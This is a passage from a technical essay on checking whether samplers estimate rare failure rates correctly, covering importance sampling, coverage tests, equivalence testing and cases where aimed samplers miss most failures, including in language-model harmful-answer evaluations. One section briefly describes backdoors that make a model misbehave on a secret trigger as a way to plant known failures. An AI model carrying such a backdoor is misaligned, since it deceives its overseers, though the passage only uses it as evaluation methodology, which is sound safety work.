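Importance sampling did best overall, but results varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, Metropolis–Hastings beat the gradient method on one distribution, scoring 0.55 to its 2.30 (lower is better), but lost 2.19 to 1.66 on another, made of Spanish tokens. One reference population is therefore a weak basis for choosing a sampler. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work there, adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better still.

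The known rates also helped to explain an error in Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Given many more samples, the method improved and then levelled off, still performing worse than the importance samplers. Random error would have kept shrinking, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the method's assumption that its two parts are independent.

The scores make the estimators look somewhat better than they are. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, which many of the methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's outputs through a fitted curve, ax^c + b. They fitted the curve to the reference rates of every target except the one they were scoring. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects that this correction requires known probabilities. On a new model, an evaluator would have only the uncorrected estimate, which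 could be zero. The paper proposes a different loss that stays finite at zero.

The reference rates are precise at the high end of the range and imprecise at the low end. A token with a rate of one in 100,000 turns up about 43,000 times in 2³² draws, so the standard error is 0.5% of the rate. A token with a rate of one in a billion turns up about four times, and the standard error is nearly half the rate. The inputs are also unlike anything users write, and a single unwanted token is easy to filter out, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge.

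### Labelled datasets as whole populations

A dataset with a correct answer for every item can serve as a complete population. Evaluators run the system on all of it and count the errors to get the true failure rate. They then hide the labels and see how well a sampler estimates that rate from a small part of the dataset. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) did this with DistilBERT, a small language model that classified texts as positive or negative. The three datasets had 1,821, 3,000 and 50,000 items, and the model's failure rates on them were 7.8%, 10.1% and 11.0%.

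One study compared seven samplers at budgets of 50 to 800 tests, with 30 repetitions each. All but plain random sampling looked for likely failures using the model's confidence or a related measure of its uncertainty, neither of which needs labels. At 200 tests, random sampling found about 17 failures on the smallest dataset, while a sampler that favored low-confidence items found 85. Random sampling's estimates of the failure rate were nevertheless among the most accurate. Stratified sampling found at least 70 failures on every dataset but had clearly the largest estimation errors. A correctly weighted stratified estimate is unbiased, so either its variance was large or something was wrong with the implementation. The published error measure can't show which, because it combines bias and variance.

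Knowing the population's failure rate also shows when repeats inflate a sampler's failure count. With 800 tests on the smallest dataset, the low-confidence sampler found 350 failures on average, but the dataset has a failure rate of 7.8%, so it contains only about 141. The sampler can pick the same item more than once, so most of the 350 must have been repeats.

Wrong labels, like a grader's mistakes, distort a reference rate most when failures are rare. If 1% of the labels in a two-way classification task are wrong, a true failure rate of 0.1% appears as about 1.1%. Asgari and colleagues' failure rates of around 10% are high enough to avoid most of this distortion, but because they are that high, the study provides little evidence about samplers for rare failures.

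### Failures put in on purpose

Researchers can also control the failure itself. A common way is a backdoor, in which training teaches a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a secret trigger. The trigger's frequency doesn't settle the failure rate, though. *SpecGuard* (2026) points out that weak backdoors fire on only some of the inputs that contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one input in 1,000 and fires 90% of the time, and the model also fails on 0.02% of ordinary inputs. The failure rate is then

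0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.0011,

and the evaluators have to measure the last two numbers before they know it.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) did the opposite, using additional training to make an existing failure rare. In their main example, they trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret strings in constant time. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A program can recognise this mistake, so grading takes little effort. Two thousand attempts usually contain no failure, and measuring the rates before and after the extra training took a few hundred thousand attempts.

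The estimator reverses the effect of the extra training and continues past the original model until the failure is common. It then grades up to about 1,000 attempts and uses the results to estimate the rare rate. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate fell within a factor of three of the reference rate, at rates down to about one in 100,000. The reference rates came from separate direct counts, so they don't depend on the estimator's assumptions. A reference rate from another version of the same method could agree with the estimate because both were wrong in the same way.

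All these populations contain a failure that somebody specified in advance, so they can show that a sampler misestimates how common that failure is, but not that it would miss a failure nobody had thought of. Yang and colleagues found clear gains for their own sampler in controlled settings, but say that complex real-world failures remain hard to test because nobody has verifiable probabilities for them. Success on a known population doesn't establish that a sampler will work on an unknown one.

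### A survey method tested on a counted population

Survey researchers have a precedent in respondent-driven sampling, which they use to study groups that have no sampling frame, such as sex workers and people who inject drugs. A few initial participants receive coupons to recruit acquaintances, who then recruit others. People with many acquaintances are more likely to receive a coupon, so the standard estimators adjust for the size of each person's network.

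*Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling* (McCreesh, Frost and colleagues, 2012) tested the method on 2,402 male heads of household in 25 Ugandan villages, a population that researchers had already counted. Starting from ten participants, recruitment produced a sample of 927. The sample was roughly representative, but some groups' shares of it were far from their shares of the population, and the method's statistical adjustment made the estimates for several of those groups worse.

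| Group | Census | Sample | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–29 | 20.2% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
| Aged 50 or over | 29.7% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Highest socioeconomic group | 25.7% | 17.9% | 17.0% |

Depending on the estimator and sample size, 31–37% of the adjusted estimates were closer to the census than the raw sample was. The 95% confidence intervals contained the census figure in 50–74% of comparisons. These comparisons cover many characteristics in one survey, so they don't measure coverage over repeated surveys, but the rates are far below 95%.

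In the census, each household had to name one person as its head, according to *Respondent Driven Sampling*, a later paper on the same villages. But interviews suggested that participants often didn't think of young unmarried men as household heads and so didn't recruit them. The reward for taking part, worth about a dollar, probably also meant less to richer men. The estimators could correct for network size but not for either of these causes. When McCreesh and colleagues instead built weights from the census data, 87% of the full-sample estimates improved, but a hidden population has no census to build weights from. They say their test may be a best case, since these men had no reason to hide.

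### When the reference rate is too coarse

Angell and colleagues judged their estimates against 10,000 direct draws for each harmful request. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, 82% of the 313 requests produced no harmful answers in these draws. Those requests could still have nonzero failure rates. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3 in 10,000. Estimates of 2 in 10,000 from one sampler and 1 in 10 million from another would therefore both be consistent with zero observed failures, although they differ by a factor of 2,000.

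A few observed failures help less than one might expect:

| Failures in 10,000 draws | Plausible true rate per 10,000 (95%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 20 | 12 to 31 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Angell and colleagues report that their method can estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, the reference for a single request is based on about one harmful answer, so it can't confirm the estimate to within a factor of three. Averaging over many requests gives better evidence because the random errors in the references partly cancel.

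When the estimate and the reference rate come from independent draws, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Suppose the reference rate is 5 failures per 10,000 with a standard error of 2.2, and a sampler estimates 9 with a standard error of 2. The difference is 4 with a standard error of 3, which is no evidence of a fault in the sampler. For comparing a single estimate, a reasonable target is a reference standard error one third of the sampler's, which makes the standard error of the difference only about 5% larger than the sampler's own.

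Averaging many runs of the sampler reduces its random error but not the error in the reference rate, so the reference needs to be more precise. In Wu and Hilton's study, the reference rate for each of the rarest tokens was based on four or five appearances, so no number of runs would be enough to reveal a 20% bias for any one of those tokens.

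## Scoring a sampler over repeated runs

A single estimate close to the reference rate is weak evidence that a sampler works. In the example of a million requests, the stratified design gave an estimate of 99.2 failures per million when the true rate was 100. But its standard error was about 40, so the next run could easily give 60. Evaluators learn more by running the sampler and its estimator many times on the same reference population, with new random numbers each time, and comparing all the estimates with the reference rate.

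Each run has to repeat every random step of a real evaluation, including the draw of test cases, any learning of the proposal distribution and the model's answers. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* warns that some programs reset their own random seed. A sampler with this fault returns nearly the same estimate every time, and evaluators could mistake the lack of variation for precision. The paper also recommends counting the runs that crash or return nothing before measuring anything else, since those runs are unlikely to be a random subset.

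### What to measure

Let μ be the reference rate, μ̂ᵢ the estimate from run i, and μ̄ the mean of the N estimates.

| Measure | Formula | Its own standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | μ̄ − μ | s/√N |
| Standard deviation, s | √(Σ(μ̂ᵢ − μ̄)² / (N − 1)) | about s/√(2N) |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | √(Σ(μ̂ᵢ − μ)² / N) | depends on the spread of the squared errors |
| Interval coverage, C | share of runs whose interval contains μ | √(C(1 − C)/N) |

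The last column matters because these measurements are estimates. With 100 runs of the stratified design, the measured bias has a standard error of 4 per million, so a true bias of 3 per million could not be reliably distinguished from zero. With 1,600 runs, the standard error falls to 1 per million.

Evaluators should also compare s with the standard error that the estimator reports in each run, because in a real evaluation they will have only the reported standard error. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) made this check on an importance sampler for rare image categories and found that its single-run variance estimates were accurate even with few labels.

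A hundred runs can be very misleading when the weights are very uneven. Suppose the evaluators test 2,000 risky requests and only 50 of the others, so that each of the 50 represents 19,800 requests. About one run in 250 finds a failure among the 50 and gives an estimate near 20,000 per million. The other runs average 20 per million. The estimator is unbiased, but two out of three batches of 100 runs would contain no such overestimate, and the measured bias in those batches would be −80 per million with a standard error below 1. Before choosing N, evaluators should work out how large a weight the design allows and how often a sampled failure will have that weight.

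### When squared error and significance tests disagree

Researchers usually summarise repeated runs with either the RMSE or a significance test for bias. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) found in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* that these two methods often rank samplers differently. They compared random sampling with active testing, which divides a dataset into groups and picks the next item to label from the group where a label should reduce uncertainty most. They used each sampler to estimate a model's accuracy, which is one minus its failure rate, and knew the true value from the fully labelled dataset.

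Zhu and colleagues used ten datasets, five for image or text classifiers and five of exam questions answered by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They ran both samplers 100 times on each dataset at budgets of 20, 60 and 80 labels. They then used a t-test to check whether each sampler's average estimate equaled the true accuracy, and counted a higher p-value as better. In 22 of the 30 combinations of dataset and budget, RMSE and the p-value favored different samplers.

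The two measures combine bias and spread in different ways:

RMSE² = bias² + variance, t = √N · bias / s.

A smaller spread lowers the RMSE but raises t, so a sampler with low variance can score better on one measure and worse on the other. The bias and standard deviation in this table follow from the published RMSEs and p-values for active testing. All figures except the p-values are in percentage points of accuracy.

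| Dataset and labels | RMSE, random | RMSE, active | p-value, active | Bias, active | Standard deviation, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 20 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁸ | 4.3 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, 80 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴⁶ | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| 20 Newsgroup, 20 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 0.044 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 Newsgroup, 80 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 | 2.9 |

On ImageNet, a large image collection, active testing gave almost the same wrong estimate in every run. Its estimates started from assumptions based on the classifier's own confidence, and 80 labels barely changed them. It still had the lower RMSE because random sampling's estimates varied so much. But random sampling's error shrinks with more labels, and at about 95 labels its RMSE would have fallen below active testing's. The significance test correctly flagged active testing's bias, which is a fifth of the model's true error rate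 of 21.3%.

The result for 20 Newsgroup, a collection of forum posts, shows the opposite weakness. With 20 labels, active testing had a bias of only about 0.7 points and an RMSE less than a third of random sampling's, yet active testing failed the significance test at the 5% level. Between 20 and 80 labels, its bias more than doubled, but its RMSE stayed at 3.4 because the variance fell enough to offset the increase.

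The figure of 22 out of 30 somewhat overstates the conflict. In eight of the 22 settings, neither sampler had a p-value below 0.05, so neither showed clear evidence of bias. For an unbiased sampler, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so ranking two such samplers by their p-values gives a random order.

### Testing whether the bias is small enough

Evaluators can use an equivalence test to judge whether a sampler's bias is small enough to accept, which neither measure shows. They first choose a tolerance, ε. The usual version, which *Equivalence Tests* explains, consists of two one-sided tests. The sampler passes only if one test rejects the hypothesis that the bias is −ε or lower and the other rejects the hypothesis that it is +ε or higher, so it fails by default when the evidence is weak.

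Write b for the observed bias and t for the critical value of the t-distribution, which is 1.66 for 100 runs and a 5% error rate. The two tests succeed when

(b + ε)/(s/√N) > t and (ε − b)/(s/√N) > t.

Multiplying out gives b > −ε + t·s/√N and b < ε − t·s/√N, which together mean

|b| + t·s/√N < ε.

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the bias to lie entirely between −ε and ε (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018, *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*). If the true bias is outside that range, the sampler passes at most 5% of the time.

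With a tolerance of 2 points, active testing passes on 20 Newsgroup with 20 labels, where the left side is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. It fails with 80 labels, where the sum is 2.3, and it fails by a wide margin on ImageNet. Random sampling is unbiased, but it also fails on ImageNet with 20 labels because its estimates vary too much for 100 runs to measure their average precisely enough. About 200 runs would give it a 90% chance of passing.

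Zhu and colleagues say that ε limits both bias and variance, but it limits variance only through s/√N, which shrinks as evaluators add runs. With enough runs, a sampler can pass even if its individual estimates are useless, so the standard deviation or RMSE needs a separate limit.

For rare failures, the tolerance should be a fraction of the reference rate, since a sampler that always returns zero could otherwise pass. Fixing the tolerance in advance doesn't guarantee that it is sensible. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of the anticlotting drug ximelagatran that met their preset margin of 2 percentage points. Advisers to the US drug regulator judged the margin too generous, and the regulator refused approval, partly because of the margin and partly because of liver toxicity.

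### A tolerance chosen from the data

To spare users the choice, Zhu and colleagues let an algorithm set the tolerance. It uses

ε = δ + t·s/√N,

where s comes from the same runs that the test will judge. Putting this into the condition for passing gives

|b| + t·s/√N < δ + t·s/√N, and so |b| < δ.

The allowance for random error cancels, so the test only compares the observed bias with δ. A sampler whose true bias is exactly δ can now pass about half the time instead of at most 5%. Campbell and Gustafson note that, in general, a margin set from the data no longer controls the error rate, and that a margin equal to the observed effect corresponds to an error rate of 50%.

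The algorithm also chooses δ from the data. It uses the smallest value it can find that gives the two samplers different verdicts at some budget. For physics questions it returned 0.0078, or 0.78 percentage points. This is 1/128, the lowest value it can return, because it starts at one half, keeps halving and stops once the remaining range is narrower than 0.01.

With 20 labels, random sampling had an RMSE of 12.6 points on those questions, so its average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 1.3. Random sampling is unbiased, but it would pass this test only about 46% of the time. A sampler with the same spread and a true bias of 2 points would pass about 15% of the time. Zhu and colleagues say the test correctly rejects active testing by 35 labels because active testing is systematically biased. But their p-values for active testing at 60 and 80 labels are 0.17 and 0.22, which is little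 evidence of any bias.

Evaluators who can't justify a tolerance do better to report |b| + t·s/√N itself. For active testing on 20 Newsgroup with 20 labels, they could say with 95% confidence that the bias is below 1.3 points, and readers could decide whether that is good enough. Koobs and Koning (2026) defend this practice in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*. Critics have objected that a claim of equivalence at such a margin succeeds by construction, and that an identical second experiment would confirm it only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound is still valid and is more useful for decisions than a pass or fail at an arbitrary margin. Evaluators do have to fix the confidence level beforehand, unless they use special methods for choosing it later.

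### How many runs a coverage check needs

Bias also makes confidence intervals miss the true value more often, and the problem gets worse as the sample grows. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, simulated a population with a true mean of 0.55 and an automatic grader whose verdicts averaged 0.50. Intervals built from the grader's verdicts alone were narrow and almost never contained the true mean. By the usual normal approximation, a 90% interval from 100 verdicts would contain the true mean in about 74% of runs, and one from 1,000 verdicts in about 6%.

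If coverage is poor, evaluators can find the cause by recomputing it with the average estimate, μ̄, in place of the reference rate. If the share of intervals that contain μ̄ is close to the nominal level, the poor coverage comes from bias. Otherwise, the intervals have the wrong width.

Coverage takes many runs to measure. For intervals that cover 95% of the time, a standard error of half a percentage point requires

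N = 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.005² = 1,900 runs.

In their study of arithmetic templates, Kim and colleagues used 100 runs per setting and computed a 99% interval from each run. They reported only settings whose observed coverage was within one percentage point of 99%, meaning that at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the reference rate. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a setting meets this rule. The last column applies the same 98% minimum to 1,000 runs.

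| True coverage | Chance of passing, 100 runs | Chance of passing, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | over 99% |
| 98% | 68% | 56% |
| 97% | 42% | 3% |
| 95% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.2% | practically zero |

Intervals with a true coverage of 95% miss five times as often as they should, but they still pass about one time in eight. That might be tolerable for a single setting fixed in advance. But Kim and colleagues tried many combinations of batch size and sample size, kept those that passed, and then calculated the savings from the narrowest intervals available at each cost. Intervals that are too narrow cover the true value too rarely, so choosing the narrowest favours settings that passed by luck. If 20 settings all had a true coverage of 95% and passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one passed would be 92%. The observed coverage of the chosen settings can't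 reveal the problem, because any setting with observed coverage below 98% was discarded.

This selection can't explain the largest savings. A normal interval with 95% coverage is 24% narrower than one with 99%, and random sampling would need about 1.7 times as many tests to narrow its interval by that much. That factor is small beside a 156-fold saving, but many of the reported savings are less than twofold. Choosing the settings on one set of runs and measuring coverage on a fresh set would remove the doubt, and it would need no new model calls because the runs reuse stored answers.

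In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a prediction method that they expected to bring no improvement, and showed that selective choices in a simulation study could easily make it look better than established methods. They recommend registering the plan of a simulation study before running it.

More runs don't help much if the rule for passing is lenient. The validation suite for GLIDE, Martinon and colleagues' software library, uses 1,000 runs. According to GLIDE's *Scientific Validation Methodology*, a method passes unless its observed coverage is significantly below the nominal level. Intervals with a true coverage of 88% would pass a 90% check in more than a third of attempts. A stricter rule would require evidence that coverage is above some minimum. For example, the rule could require evidence that nominal 95% intervals cover at least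 93% of the time. This takes about 1,200 runs for a 90% chance of passing if the true coverage is 95%.

A coverage check also applies only to failure rates similar to the one tested. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of ASI for Mean Estimation* tests a sampler that picks about 200 of 4,400 items to label, favouring those on which the automatic grader is least reliable. To stay within budget, the sampler gives some items zero probability of selection, five of them in the published example. Excluding those five, 0.1% of the pool, has no noticeable effect when the true rate is 55%. If one item in 1,000 were a failure, those five could include every failure in the pool.

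### Intervals for a handful of weighted failures

Chen and colleagues at Waymo used far more runs to test intervals for weighted event rates. In their model, the number of driving segments in a million miles follows a Poisson distribution. The estimate is the sum of the confirmed events' weights, and because both the number of events and their weights are random, it is a compound Poisson variable. With only a few confirmed events, it is hard to estimate how many to expect or how large the unseen weights might be.

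They compared three kinds of interval:

- The Poisson bootstrap randomly repeats or drops the observed events, thousands of times over, and takes percentiles of the total weights.
- Gamma intervals use a Gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the weighted total. For the upper limit they add a "next weight", an allowance for one more event. A variant called mid-P mixes the distributions behind the two limits.
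- The exponential bootstrap, their new method, multiplies each observed weight by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean one. The upper limit includes a next weight multiplied in the same way.

The exponential distribution comes from the waiting times between events in a Poisson process. If reviewers confirm n events, the expected number lies somewhere between the waiting time for the nth event and the waiting time for the next one. When every event has a weight of 100, the definitions give these 90% intervals:

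| Confirmed events | Estimate | Poisson bootstrap | Exponential bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 to 300 | 5 to 474 |
| 5 | 500 | 200 to 900 | 197 to 1,051 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 | 543 to 1,696 |

If a design yields 0.1 confirmed events on average, 90% of runs fall in the first row, where the Poisson bootstrap always misses the true rate.

For their main simulations, Chen and colleagues generated about a million candidate events per run, of which one in 1,000 was real. They varied the share sent for review from 0 to 5% and ran each setting 10,000 times, enough to estimate 90% coverage with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The sampler selected each candidate with probability proportional to its chance of being real raised to a power, and they varied that power to change how strongly the sampler favoured likely events. A power of 0 gives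 uniform sampling, 0.5 gives the lowest variance, and they call 0.9 greedy.

The exponential bootstrap maintained its coverage in most settings, but its intervals were wider when there were few events. One of the Gamma intervals did about as well. The mid-P variant was the best at a power of 0.1 and usually at 0.5, but its coverage was far too low at 0.9. At that power, even the exponential bootstrap's coverage was somewhat too low for some small review budgets.

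The weak point is the estimate of the next weight. A greedy sampler gives low probabilities to events it considers unlikely, so the weights that matter most may belong to events that reviewers haven't seen. Chen and colleagues estimate the next weight from an assumed power. When they assumed a power of 0.5 and the true power was 0.9, their 90% intervals missed the true rate in more than 35% of runs at some small budgets. With another greedy rule, no method had adequate coverage until the budget was large enough. Chen and colleagues describe diagnosing a sampler's quality as an open problem.

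The example from real driving data falls in this difficult range, with less than 1% of candidates reviewed and a fitted power of 0.9. Reviewers confirmed 38 events with a combined weight of 231 in one category and a single event with a weight of 385 in another, so one event makes up more than 60% of the total weight of about 615. The 90% interval was 226 to 2,060 with the exponential bootstrap and 171 to 1,372 with the Poisson bootstrap. Nobody knows the true rate here, so the only reason to prefer the wider interval comes from the simulations.

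One Gamma interval had another defect in the same data. Its lower limit was 148 for the first category alone but 141 for both categories together, even though the combined rate can't be lower than the rate for the first category. The exponential bootstrap can't produce this contradiction.

### A specification for a repeated-run test

An adequate test of a sampler could follow these rules:

1. Before the scored runs, write down the reference populations, the number of test cases per run, the sampler's settings, the number of runs and the tolerances. Set the tolerance for bias as a fraction of the reference rate. Tune the sampler only on separate runs.
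2. Include populations and sample sizes that yield fewer than five failures per run on average, and some where the sampler's guesses about likely failures are poor.
3. Use about 2,000 runs per setting, and more if a rare, heavily weighted failure could dominate the average. Repeat every random step in each run, and count runs that crash or return zero.
4. Report the bias, standard deviation, RMSE, interval coverage and average interval width, with standard errors for the first four. Count separately the intervals that lie entirely below the reference rate, since those understate the danger.
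5. Accept the bias only if its 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance. If the reference rate has a standard error r, use √(s²/N + r²) as the standard error of the bias.
6. Accept the intervals only if the lower confidence limit for their coverage is above a minimum set in advance, such as 93% for 95% intervals. Set a separate limit for the RMSE.

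## How a sampler aimed at failures can miss most of them

A sampler that mixes in some draws from the target population, as recommended earlier, can still produce an estimate far below the true failure rate in nearly every run. In the example of a million requests, suppose 100 make the system fail. Of these, 20 are among the 10,000 requests that the filter marks as risky, and the other 80 are scattered among the other 990,000.

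### Right on average, wrong in most runs

Suppose the evaluators make 10,000 draws, 90% from the risky group and 10% from the whole population. On each draw, the probability of picking a given risky request is

0.9/10,000 + 0.1/1,000,000 = 0.0000901,

and the probability of picking any other given request is 0.0000001. Every request makes up one millionth of the population, so the importance weight is about 0.011 for a risky request and 10 for any other.

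On average, the sample contains 18 failures from the risky group. Each adds 0.011/10,000, or 1.1 per million, to the estimate, and together they add 20 per million, which is the correct amount. The sample contains an average of only 10,000 × 80 × 0.0000001 = 0.08 scattered failures, but each one adds 10/10,000, or 1,000 per million.

| Scattered failures drawn | Share of runs | Typical estimate, per million | Its 95% interval |
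|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3% | 20 | 11 to 29 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 1,020 | 0 to 2,980 |
| 2 or more | 0.3% | 2,020 or more | 0 to 4,790 or more |

The average estimate over all runs is 20 + 0.08 × 1,000 = 100 per million, exactly the true rate. But almost no run produces an estimate close to 100. Most estimates are five times too low, and the rest are at least ten times too high. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 8% of runs, and those are the runs with the worst estimates.

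Over repeated runs, the standard error of this design is 283 per million. A plain random sample of the same size would have one of 100, so aiming at the risky group has made the estimate much less precise. The evaluators can't see this, because the standard error they calculate from a typical run is about 5. They can't tell from the weights of the sampled failures either, because in most runs those weights are all the same. A real evaluation usually has only one run, but a test of 100 runs on a population with a known rate would almost certainly expose the problem, because the chance that all 100 miss the scattered failures is 0.03%.

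### Underestimates with small reported errors

The problem can be far more extreme. Suppose each input is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when the number is above 4 or below −4. Each side contributes about 3.2 failures per 100,000 inputs, for a total of 6.3. An evaluator who knows only about the upper side draws 10,000 inputs from a normal distribution centred on 4, and about half of them fail. The resulting estimate is about 3.2 failures per 100,000, about half the true rate, with a reported standard error of about 2%.

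This estimator is also unbiased, since a normal distribution can produce any number. But the missing half of the failure rate depends on draws below −4. Each draw has a probability of about 6 in 10 quadrillion of landing there, so in practice none will, and any that did would have a weight of at least 26 billion.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. As failures become rarer, the true relative variance grows exponentially, while the error the evaluator would calculate from the sample probably stays modest. In a longer treatment, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain that the results look the same as if the set of failures were smaller. The shortfall depends on how much of the failure rate comes from regions the sampler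 doesn't target. In *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026), a sampler aimed at one of four equally likely failure regions gives an estimate that settles at a quarter of the true failure rate, again with a small reported error.

Samplers that learn where failures lie can have the same problem. Arief, Huang and colleagues tested several on a two-dimensional problem with two main failure regions. One, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly moves its proposal towards the failures it has found. When they limited the proposal to a single normal distribution, the method found only one region and its estimates were about 50% too low, even though the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Another, adaptive multilevel splitting, works through a series of increasingly severe outcomes and copies the cases that get furthest. Its estimates were 30–40% too low. The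 cross-entropy method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but evaluators normally don't know how many failure regions there are.

They also simulated a self-driving car following a human driver, for which they had no reference rate. The single-proposal and splitting estimates looked stable, and the only sign that they were too low was that more flexible samplers gave higher estimates. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) analyzes a similar case, in which 1,000 draws almost always give an estimate 46% too low, and leaves how to diagnose the problem to future work.

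### Agreement with direct counts

A convenient way to aim at a language model's failures is to sample from a variant of the model that fails more often and give each failing answer an importance weight. This sampler chooses answers to a fixed request instead of choosing requests, but the arithmetic is the same.

Angell and colleagues tested this method on their 313 harmful requests with five models. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers with one from 10,000 direct answers. The two generally agreed, and the weighted estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the method works for failures common enough to count directly.

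The comparison can't show whether the method works for rarer harmful answers, because Angell and colleagues left out every request with no harmful answers among the direct samples. By their counts, this left about 85 of the 313 requests for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. For one request to Phi-4, the weighted estimate was 5 harmful answers per trillion, far too low to check against 10,000 direct answers. The estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the variant rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would write.

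Leaving out the zeros also distorts the comparison for the rarest failures that remain. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing any harmful answers in 10,000 tries. If it does, the direct estimate is at least one in 10,000, ten times the true rate. An accurate weighted estimate would then look ten times too low, as if the sampler had missed most of the failures.

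Angell and colleagues also chose one variant for each model based on a tenth of the requests, then used it for every request. A variant that works well for most requests may be a poor proposal for a request whose harmful answers take an unusual form.

### When the sampled failures have the wrong form

Reichherzer and colleagues measured how much this matters by applying both extrapolation and reweighting to the same graded answers. Extrapolation produced the result mentioned earlier, with 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three of direct counts.

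For the extrapolation, they measure the failure rate of one variant, and from the probabilities of its failing answers they work out how quickly the logarithm of the rate falls along a path of variants leading back to the model of interest. They then assume that it keeps falling at the same speed:

estimated rate = variant's rate × e^(−slope × distance).

A variant that fails 12% of the time, with a slope of 2 and a distance of 4.5, would give an estimate of 0.12 × e⁻⁹, or about 1.5 in 100,000. Reweighting doesn't need a constant slope, but it can only count kinds of failure that appear in the sample.

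In 29 of the 41 tests, the model completed a short expression that could go wrong in essentially one way. Reweighting did very well on these tests. With a proposal chosen in a graded pilot, its typical error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it needed about four times as many graded answers.

In the other 12, the model wrote whole functions, which could fail in several ways. For each, Reichherzer and colleagues calculated failure-form coverage, the share of failures in the direct count whose program also appeared among the failures sampled from the variants. Two programs counted as the same if they differed only in blank lines and in spaces at the start or end of a line. The table gives seven of the 12 results, with each estimate divided by the direct rate, so 1 means perfect agreement.

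| Failure-form coverage | Failures in direct count | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 5 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 23 | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 20 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 29 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 37 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, reweighting gave 1.3% of the direct rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. The interval misses the direct rate because it comes from resampling the failures in the batch, which can't add forms of failure that the batch lacks. In the second row, a rare failure turned up once and pushed the estimate to 11 times the direct rate. The million-request example had the same two outcomes. Extrapolation was closest on all five targets with coverage below 90%. On all seven with higher coverage, one of the two reweighting estimates was closest, either the one in the table or the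 one that used a pilot.

The second and third rows come from a task in which the model writes code to convert a data file from one format to another. Reichherzer and colleagues set out to measure failures in which the code loaded the file unsafely. But in all 13 failures in the two direct counts, the code loaded the file safely and failed the security test because it didn't catch an error. A sampler can therefore produce many failures of the expected kind while missing the kind that actually occurs.

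Making failures more common can make this worse. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues reweighted answers from variants further along the path, which fail more often. At one setting, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct rate. One step further, the median error was only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single sequence had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at the previous setting, and it didn't appear in the new batch. They ran this experiment only once, so it doesn't show how often such a loss happens.

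Failure-form coverage explains these results well, but evaluators can't calculate it in practice. It requires a large collection of failures from the original model, and the direct count for the first row alone took about 175,000 answers. An evaluator with that many graded answers could use the direct rate instead.

Extrapolation also needs a reference. It was five times too high on one target in the table and eight times too low on another. Reichherzer and colleagues excluded two other targets because the chosen variant failed more than half the time, a rule they added after collecting the direct counts. On those two, extrapolation would have been 10.8 and 71 times too high, while reweighting came within about 6%. Counting both as misses would change the result from 37 of 41 to 37 of 43.

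### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to take more draws from the target population. In the million-request example, the effect for 10,000 draws is as follows:

| Share drawn from the whole population | Largest weight | Runs with no scattered failures | True standard error, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99% | 894 |
| 10% | 10 | 92% | 283 |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 127 |
| 96% | 1.04 | 46% | 93 |
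| 100% | 1 | 45% | 100 |

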